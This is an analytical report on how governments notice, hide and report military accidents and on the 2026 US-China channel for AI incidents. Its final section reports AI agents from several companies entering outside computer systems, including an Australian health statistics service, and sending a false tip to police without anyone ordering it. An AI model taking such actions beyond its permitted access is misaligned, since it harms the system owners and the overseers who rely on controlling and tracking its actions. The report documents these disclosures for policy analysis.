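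Britain's defence ministry judged that Russia had probably lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. Analysts suspected Ukrainian jamming. The Independent reported that Russian forces then fired a ballistic missile at the crash site, but that Ukrainian soldiers seemed to have already removed important parts.

The Russian government seems to have made no formal statement. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* found that neither Moscow nor Kyiv had commented officially. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* reported, however, that Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials who spoke of a malfunction on a test flight. Such anonymous briefings give the domestic public an explanation that the defence ministry can later disown.

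Russia lost little by staying silent. It was already at war with Ukraine, so nobody could mistake the flight for the start of a war, and no ally or airline was waiting for an answer. By contrast, India in 2022 faced a rival on alert, and several foreign governments were demanding that Iran explain how their citizens had died.

### What outsiders could detect

| Accident | Outside evidence | How soon | Who had the wreckage | First official admission | Still unexplained or disputed |
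|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrahMos, 2022 | Radar track, debris | During the flight | Pakistan | 2 days | Why the crew's error led to a launch |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Ground and sound waves, local radiation | Recorded at once, public within 2 days | Russia | Same day for the explosion, 2 days for the nuclear link | What exploded |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Foreign intelligence, video | Public the next day | Iran | 3 days | Why the operators fired |
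| Okhotnik, 2024 | Video, debris | Same day | Ukraine | None | Why control failed |

In the cost model, the probability of exposure was close to 1 for all four events, which should have made hiding them pointless, but it was much lower for their causes. Radar shows a missile's path but not whether anyone meant to fire it, and debris can identify a weapon without revealing what its crew did wrong. Once a rival has the evidence, the state can no longer decide whether the accident becomes public, but it can still choose when to confirm it and how to explain it.

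The timing of disclosure matters because the first outside accounts are often wrong. Pakistan probably misidentified the launch site of the Indian missile. A Ukrainian official initially said that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian bomber at Kostiantynivka, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. That mistake was harmless, but Pakistan could have made a much worse one about the Indian missile. The Indian government knew that nobody had ordered the launch, which was what Pakistan most needed to know, but did not disclose this for two days.

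These four accidents came to light because they happened near a border, a city, a battlefield or a network of sensors, so the speed of their exposure may not be typical. A drone that stops responding to its operators over an empty test range and crashes there leaves almost nothing for foreigners to find.

### An accident that the rival denies

A rival's evidence also exposes an accident only if the rival is willing to use it. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and rumours spread that India had struck the Kirana Hills, a Pakistani range linked to the country's nuclear programme. ThePrint's *Did India hit ‘nuke storage’ facility in Pakistan’s Kirana Hills?* reports that Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed Indian air operations, denied it at a press briefing and thanked a reporter for telling him that the hills had nuclear installations.

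On 25 August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, gave a different account. India had sent Harops to the area. These Israeli-designed drones circle in search of a radar and then dive into it. Chauhan said that one failed to find its target, ran low on fuel and came down on the Kirana Hills, according to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). He insisted that Bharti had been right to say India did not *target* the hills. But Bharti had reportedly denied that India hit them, which is a different claim, though he may have believed it at the time.

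Pakistan rejected Chauhan's account and said that no strategic assets or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). If Chauhan is right, Pakistan had the wreckage for fifteen months and chose not to disclose it. It would have had a plausible reason, since disclosure would have meant admitting that a stray drone had reached a site connected with its nuclear weapons, and perhaps facing demands at home to respond. Chauhan was speaking as a retired officer at a think tank, so his lecture does not count as an admission by the Indian state. He also seems to have inferred the crash rather than documented it, and The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026) is sceptical of his wider account of the fighting. Unless one of the two governments produces debris or flight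 data, nobody else can tell whether India had a serious accident next to a nuclear site or Chauhan was mistaken.

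## Agreements to notify other states of accidents

India stayed silent for two days about the cruise missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022, despite a 1991 agreement to report airspace violations. Two newer agreements between the countries did not apply. A 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice before either side tests a ballistic missile, which coasts along a high arc after its engine burns out. The missile India fired, a BrahMos, flies under power all the way, and India was not testing it. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents relating to nuclear weapons, but the missile was unarmed.

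Notification agreements commit states to tell each other promptly about specified events. States have signed them for half a century, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. The older agreements have worked well for planned events, such as missile tests, but poorly for accidents.

### What states have promised to report

| Agreement | What triggers a report | Who hears, and how fast | What the duty leaves out |
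|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | A possible nuclear detonation, or an unexplained reading on a missile warning system, that could lead to nuclear war | The other party, immediately | Accidents with no risk of war |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Affected states and the IAEA, "forthwith" | Nuclear weapons accidents, which states may report if they wish |
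| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, with data exchanges from 1987 | No duty to report accidents; yearly forms cover laboratories and unusual outbreaks | All members, by 15 April each year | Anything a state leaves off the form |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A disease or other health event that meets two of four tests | WHO, within 24 hours of the state's assessment | No military exemption |
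| India-Pakistan missile test agreement, 2005 | A planned ballistic missile test | The other party, at least three days ahead | Cruise missiles and accidental launches |
| India-Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | A nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout or start a nuclear war | The other party, immediately | Accidents with other weapons |

Under the 1971 agreement, a state that reports an accident with one of its nuclear weapons must also try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. This lets the rival check the report, since a government that had launched a missile on purpose would be unlikely to destroy it in flight. Each state must also tell the other if its warning radar picks up an unidentified object and the reading could create a risk of war. Urgent messages go over the Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963.

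There is no well-known case of either side formally using the clause on accidental detonations. The closest may be the accident on the Soviet submarine K-219, which had an explosion in a missile tube in the Atlantic on 3 October 1986. Within about a day, before the submarine sank, Gorbachev informed President Reagan and Tass announced the accident. When the Soviet navy lost the submarine K-129 in 1968, it announced nothing. The agreement probably did not cause the change, because the explosion on K-219 was unlikely to set off a nuclear warhead or start a war. The Soviet government had other reasons to disclose the accident. The damaged submarine was on the surface, where American aircraft could see it, the Chernobyl disaster had happened five months earlier, and Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Iceland.

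The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those in submarines, but its list of facilities omits nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. Under the convention, a state must first report the time, place and nature of an accident. It can send this warning before it knows the cause or the size of the release, which it must supply as it learns them.

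The health regulations require the most of governments. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event, and must then tell WHO within a day if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always reportable. Governments must also share information about unexpected events whatever their "origin or source", which includes leaks from army laboratories. WHO may also ask a government about an unofficial report, and the government then has 24 hours to reply.

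### Why states sign and then stay silent

In most of these agreements, the state that had the accident decides whether it was serious enough to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from used nuclear fuel. The quantities were harmless there, but French specialists estimated that the release would have justified protecting people within a few kilometres of its source. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the most likely origin was Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion. Russia's nuclear corporation denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has ever reported an accident. Even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have argued that it had no duty to report it, because the convention covers only releases that could affect safety in another country.

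Without military exemptions, there might be fewer notification agreements. A defence ministry is more likely to let diplomats sign a convention on reactors if it can keep accidents involving warheads secret. But the exemption then covers the accidents that a rival would most want to know about.

Verification by outsiders could expose false reports. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials thought it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats, which is the tradeoff between security and transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe. The yearly forms therefore remain unchecked, and in most years fewer than half of the members have filed them. The Soviet Union took part in the yearly reporting from the beginning while running the largest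 germ weapons programme in the world.

Members may also call a meeting to consult about a suspected violation. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft, and Russia in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting settled the dispute. The procedure is better suited to making an accusation than to admitting an accident, because the accused state has a strong reason to defend itself.

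Officials may also lack permission to use a working channel. In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace and crossed the country. Beijing called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, while Washington called it a spy balloon. If the wind did carry it off course, China had lost control of it, whatever its purpose. China's foreign ministry expressed regret on 3 February, the day after the Pentagon disclosed the balloon. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down, and the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, although the two defence ministries had shared a dedicated telephone link since 2008.

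Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, cites this refusal as a reason to doubt the military line. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports her view that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers in this system have little authority to act on their own.

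The refusal was also a form of protest. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Six months earlier, China had cancelled several military talks because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. A government that refuses to talk as a protest will tend to do so when relations are worst, which is also when an accident is most likely to look like an attack.

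A warning also has to reach the right people in the receiving state. Norway told Russia weeks ahead that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They saw what looked like a missile launched from a submarine, and President Yeltsin's nuclear command case was activated before the rocket fell harmlessly near Spitsbergen.

Even the health regulations, with their precise deadlines, depend on a government's willingness to answer, because WHO has no power to punish a late reply. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It received information from officials on 3 January, although the rules allow only one day.

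Notices of planned events face fewer of these difficulties. India and Pakistan routinely tell each other about missile tests, and the United States and Russia have kept up launch notices through periods of very poor relations. China gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, although no agreement required it to. A planned test embarrasses nobody, and its organisers can get the message approved in advance. Accidents are embarrassing, and a notice about one has no advance approval unless governments have already settled its wording and who may send it.

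### The American proposal and the September agreement

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, four days before President Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping at the White House. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared it to the transparency that countries want in any activity that crosses borders.

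According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent then told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two sides needed to discuss issues such as hostile non-state groups and out-of-control AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through many steps on their own. He expected officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The setting was practical because the two countries' trade negotiators were meeting regularly and their relations were fairly good. But treasury and commerce officials do not command missiles, drones or military cyber units.

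The agreement came at the end of Xi's visit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. A White House fact sheet listed the same two commitments but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

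The arrangement includes no enforcement or verification, so Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that lower the risk of rivals misreading each other. The arrangement would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. This probably made it easier to accept, because Trump had resisted calls to slow American AI development, fearing that doing so would help China catch up.

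Some Chinese commentary was more ambitious. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the details would have to wait for November. It listed what the two sides needed to settle: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report. The last item implies a penalty, which would go beyond a confidence-building measure. The commentary also argued that without reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop.

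### Bessent's November account

Bessent described the arrangement again in a speech on 10 November, shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises the plan as a dialogue in which the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Either government could use the channel to notify the other quickly of such an incident involving its own models.

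Bessent also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could delay even those.

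Four matters remained undefined in public.

The most basic question is how serious an incident must be before a state has to notify others. A state would presumably have to report an AI agent that breaks into a power grid but not a chatbot that ignores an instruction, and most incidents will fall between the two. A government could also wait until it knows the cause of an incident before deciding that it is serious, and by then the warning may be useless.

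The two governments had also not said who would staff the channel. Whoever answers a call at night needs the authority to speak and some understanding of AI, and must know whom to wake. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while in the United States responsibility for it is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies.

They also had not said what a government should do when it receives an alert. It might hold its fire, isolate a network, look for the same fault in its own systems or just acknowledge the message. A state has little reason to send an alert quickly if it cannot expect any of these responses.

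It was just as unclear whether the channel would cover military systems. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's "models". A commercial model that escapes from a laboratory would fit that description, but a defence ministry could say that a drone swarm or a classified cyber weapon does not. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described military talks as continuing while the leaders set up the channel, which leaves open whether anyone intends to combine the two.

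The channel also depends on companies telling their governments what has happened. Bessent has said that AI laboratories must take responsibility for agents that get out of control. He blamed OpenAI's management for one such case, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Holding companies responsible should encourage them to prevent accidents, but it could delay reports if companies expect the government to punish them for reporting.

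### Whether the November exchange took place

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, reports that the two leaders clearly differed on international rules.

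The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not mention the channel. On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for November.

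As of 5 December, there is no good public evidence that a separate exchange took place or that the channel is working. The September round was part of the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry did not call it a dialogue on AI until four days later. Officials travelling with the leaders could have met quietly in Shenzhen in the same way. But both governments had announced the exchange in advance, and two weeks of silence suggests that it was postponed or that it produced nothing they wanted to publish. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

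The agreement on human involvement goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is uncertain because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. The actions of a single patrol drone, or of a defensive program that counterattacks a network, might not count as major but could still cause an incident.

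A promise of human control could also make accidents harder to admit. If an AI system attacked a foreign network without an order, the government that owned it would have to admit the accident and perhaps also that it had given the system more freedom than promised. Soviet officials faced a far more serious version of this problem at Sverdlovsk. The two governments could reduce the difficulty by agreeing that an incident report does not count as an admission of a violation.

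### Proposals for military AI

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to stop dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft. That agreement set rules for approaching and signalling, banned mock attacks and had naval officers meet every year to review incidents. A new agreement could do the same for uncrewed ships and aircraft, and reduce doubts about whether a human had intended what a machine did.

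The naval meetings worked partly because officers dealt with many small incidents routinely and in private, so no single complaint became a national humiliation. But both navies already knew about each encounter because they had been there. A similar agreement would help states work out why a drone rammed a foreign ship, but it would do little to reveal a failure that only one side had seen.

China and the United States have held maritime safety talks of their own since 1998, with less success. They disagree about whether American forces should operate near China at all, so a discussion of safe distances easily becomes an argument about the right to be there, and the same would be true of talks about autonomous ships.

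Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed measures for the United States and China. They belong to a private dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and they published their recommendations two weeks before the September summit. Both want red lines, meaning actions that each government promises never to leave to a machine. AsiaOne reports that Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since the two governments could otherwise use the term while giving machines very different degrees of autonomy.

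Jiang's hotline would link the two militaries, though neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A government could use the hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that an operation is under investigation may be the most valuable use, because officials could do so before they know what went wrong. India could have sent Pakistan a message like this in 2022 without revealing anything about how its crews prepare their missiles.

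Freeman's doubts about the existing military line also apply to this one. Christopher LaRoche raised a different problem with the September agreement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes' summary, he accepts that crisis contacts were useful in the Cold War, but argues that the United States and China share no criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond to one. One side could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

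Negotiators could deal with much of LaRoche's objection by writing a list of reportable incidents, practising with invented cases and revising the list each year. Freeman's objection is harder to meet, because a better-worded agreement would not give a Chinese duty officer permission to call. China's leaders would have to grant that permission in advance, for a short standard message that commits them to nothing else. It is uncertain whether they would, though their notices of missile tests suggest that they can authorise routine messages.

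Jiang argues for a hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people can intervene. But people also have to write, approve and read the messages, so any hotline would be too slow to stop the first few seconds of such an exchange. It could still stop governments from retaliating deliberately an hour later, which is probably the more dangerous step.

The receiving government must also decide whether to believe the message, as Pakistan had to in 2022. The 1971 agreement suggests that the sender could partly address this problem by also taking an action an attacker would not want to take. It could shut down the system, recall its other drones of the same type or give the victim the technical details needed to block an intrusion.

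### Making a report worth sending

The cost model suggests starting with features that make an admission less damaging, such as a short first notice that reports an accident without giving its cause, and confidentiality, if the rival respects it. Suppose that a public admission does a state 10 units of harm, as in the model's starting case, and that a private warning does 3 if it stays private and 10 if it leaks. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent, the warning does 3.7 units of harm on average, and hiding the accident is worse once the chance of exposure exceeds about 18 percent. If the chance of a leak is 90 percent, the average harm is 9.3, and hiding is worse only once the chance of exposure exceeds about 55 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a rival that publicises what it hears in confidence can make future warnings much less likely.

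Exchanging messages frequently would also help. If the two sides report only catastrophes, the recipient will assume the worst before reading any message. If they also exchange test messages, notices of exercises and reports of minor faults, an officer can send another message without causing alarm or needing a minister's signature. The drawback is that an important warning could get lost among trivial ones.

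Other features give states more to lose by hiding an accident. The strongest evidence is Ge's finding that reporting rose after WHO gained the power to publish without a government's consent. The United States and China are unlikely to give an outside body that power over military AI. A more modest alternative would let either side ask about a suspicious event and require the other to answer by a deadline. An official who can now say nothing about an accident would then have to tell the truth, tell a specific lie or miss the deadline, and the rival could penalise a lie or a missed deadline separately from the accident.

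Penalties alone would achieve little when exposure is unlikely. If the probability of exposure is 10 percent, raising the penalty for lying from 5 to 20 adds only 1.5 to the expected penalty. Practical help in return for a report, like the meningitis vaccine, is an incentive whatever the chance of exposure. The rival might share a software fix or warn that it has seen the same fault.

Unlike the other features, confidentiality makes it easier to hide an accident from the public. A government that has privately reassured its rival has less reason to tell its own citizens, and the rival has promised to keep the accident secret. Two states could use such a channel to prevent a war while people living near the accident learned nothing about it. The 1986 convention limits this risk by requiring the state that had the accident to warn every other state the fallout may reach, but it does not require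 that state to warn its own citizens.

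## How failures of military software and AI are noticed and admitted

The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up for AI incidents will help only if each government notices its own incidents. Other countries can detect fallout or find debris from a stray missile, but failed software may leave only a log, which usually belongs to the organisation whose software failed.

### What a software failure leaves behind

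At Sverdlovsk the KGB took the hospital records, but investigators worked out what had happened from gravestones and the airport's wind readings, which survived. A software failure leaves fewer such records for outsiders. An error on a screen can't be distinguished from a correct answer until somebody checks it. The log that would reveal the error may sit on a classified network, and a routine clean-up may delete it before anyone thinks to look. Investigators may also need the exact version of the program that was running, which the next update replaces.

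If people die, outsiders learn about the accident but still cannot see its cause. Somebody was usually operating the system, so officials can blame human error, and they may be partly right. A reactor or missile may have a physical fault that engineers can find afterwards, but a badly designed program may have worked exactly as its makers intended.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies American military accidents involving software. Investigators usually say that software failed only if the code did not meet its written requirements. By that standard, an accident caused by a confusing display counts as the error of the person who misread it. After the destroyer *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

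Ding traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor completes the specification, then the design, then the code, and users try the system only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Boards of inquiry tend not to examine how the software was bought and developed, so they can miss the main cause of an accident even when nobody lies. Their members are typically military operators, who have reason to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system.

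### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was guarding the area but did not fire.

The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, explained the failure in a report a year later. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer cut it off after 24 digits. Each tick was therefore wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud covers nearly 600 metres in that time. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky and found nothing, so the system dismissed the original detection as a false alarm.

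Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. Israeli crews had noticed the loss of accuracy and reported it to the Americans two weeks before the attack. According to Ding, specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. The Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

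Everyone knew at once that the barracks had been hit, but no one could see the cause from outside. Officials initially said that the Scud had broken up on its way down. In May, about three months after the strike, *The New York Times* reported that Army investigators blamed the computer. The initial explanation may have been an honest guess, since crews who saw nothing unusual on their screens could not have known about the fault in the computer's clock.

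Three months is fast compared with most accidents in the historical record. The dead were American soldiers, and Congress had investigators who could demand the technical details. Admitting the fault also revealed little that an enemy could use, because the war was over and the Army had already corrected the software. A government that discovers a similar fault during a war, with no correction ready, has much more reason to keep quiet.

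### What the *Vincennes* recorded

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter. The crew fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the shooting to reporters the same day.

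The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its radar data on tape. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reviewed the tapes, and the Pentagon published a censored version of the inquiry's report on 19 August.

| | Crowe's account, 3 July | The ship's recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily since take-off |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
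| Identification signal | Signs of an F-14 | Civilian code only |
| Route | Outside the commercial air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Every claim in Crowe's account was wrong, but he was probably repeating what the crew had told their superiors. Gorbachev similarly relied on Chernobyl's managers on the morning of the explosion. Unlike Gorbachev, the Pentagon had a record, kept by Aegis, that the crew's memories could not alter, and it corrected the main errors after 47 days. The correction might have taken longer if the aircraft had been military and on a secret mission. Iran had the wreckage and knew the airliner's flight plan, so the first account could not have lasted.

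The Pentagon was much slower to correct what it had said about the ship's location. The *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian territorial waters, not in international waters as the Navy had said. Crowe acknowledged this on American television in 1992, four years later. The Navy knew where its own cruiser had been, so ignorance cannot explain the delay.

It is harder to say why the crew misread a correct display. Ding points to its design by RCA, the main contractor. The display gave an aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was climbing or descending. To find out during a battle, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships off Vietnam, had pushed for a climb indicator in the mid-1970s and lost the argument. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting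 of a few hours.

There is also evidence that the crew may have correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy officer who reconstructed the events, found that Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. An operator who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. If so, it is misleading to call the mistake human error, because nothing alerted the crew to the change.

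By Ding's count, the 153-page Fogarty report refers more than 70 times to Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, and never to RCA. This is a rough measure, since an inquiry into a decision to fire is bound to discuss the man who made it. A General Accounting Office report that listed many weaknesses in the testing of Aegis is better evidence. It appeared three weeks after the shooting but drew on interviews conducted beforehand, so its criticisms cannot be hindsight.

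The crew might have shot down the airliner even with a clearer display. They had four minutes between first seeing it and firing, and Rogers had taken his ship into Iranian waters to pursue speedboats. Bad design and bad judgement probably both contributed, but officials told the public only about the bad judgement.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September, relying on four anonymous people familiar with it.

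*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of what the sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. By the time officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had produced it, military aircraft were in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

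The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the regional headquarters that had supplied the information about the cargo, did not respond to CNN. Within four days, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Bessent proposed a notification system to Chinese officials two days after the story appeared, but there is no public sign that Washington had told Beijing about the near miss before CNN reported it.

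CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was entirely false depends on a source's word. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Without the chatbot's logs, outsiders cannot tell whether it invented the nuclear parts, misread a classified intercept or answered a badly worded question.

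This was a near miss but not a loss of control. An analyst chose to ask the chatbot a question, and it gave a wrong answer. People circulated the report, sent up the aircraft and called off the boarding. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have been the result of a mistaken order.

The episode is still useful evidence of how an AI failure can go unnoticed or unmentioned. The familiar format made the report look like ordinary intelligence work, and officials discovered the chatbot's part in it only because they decided to check. If they had boarded the ship and found harmless machinery, Washington could truthfully have told Beijing that it had acted on faulty intelligence, without mentioning AI. News coverage had already begun to shift attention away from the AI in a similar way. A summary line on The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes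 the misidentification to the analyst.

The armed forces also have no single place where such errors would be noticed. Schuler cites CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying the systems' output.

### The school in Minab

An American strike early in the same war shows how hard it can be to tell human error from software error. The strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. AI helped select targets on a large scale in that war, and many people suspected it had chosen the school.

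Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who denied that AI was to blame. Former military leaders said the site would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. CNN's sources also said that American commanders had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school.

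But the outdated intelligence also had a software cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool that was not linked to the official database of targets, so the planners never saw the note. "Human error" is therefore an incomplete description even if AI had no part in choosing the target. In Ding's terms, whoever designed two systems that did not share information made one of the decisions that led to the strike.

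People were pressing to know whether a human had checked the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Foreigners could see the ruined school, but only the American military had the records that would show whether anyone had made that check.

### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies had a closer equivalent of a loss of control when their models took actions on other people's computers that nobody had ordered. The main evidence was again in logs, held by the companies, which did publish, though not quickly.

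Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the models' behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. On 9 October Anthropic published another report on unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In July, one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business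 Times*.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from them. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

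| Case | Event | Company detected it | Company told those affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian health statistics | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | By about September | About September | 9 October |
| Anthropic, four break-ins | First by July | First by 30 July | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta, one company | By August | By August | Unclear | August |
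| Google, three companies | By September | By September | Unclear | September |

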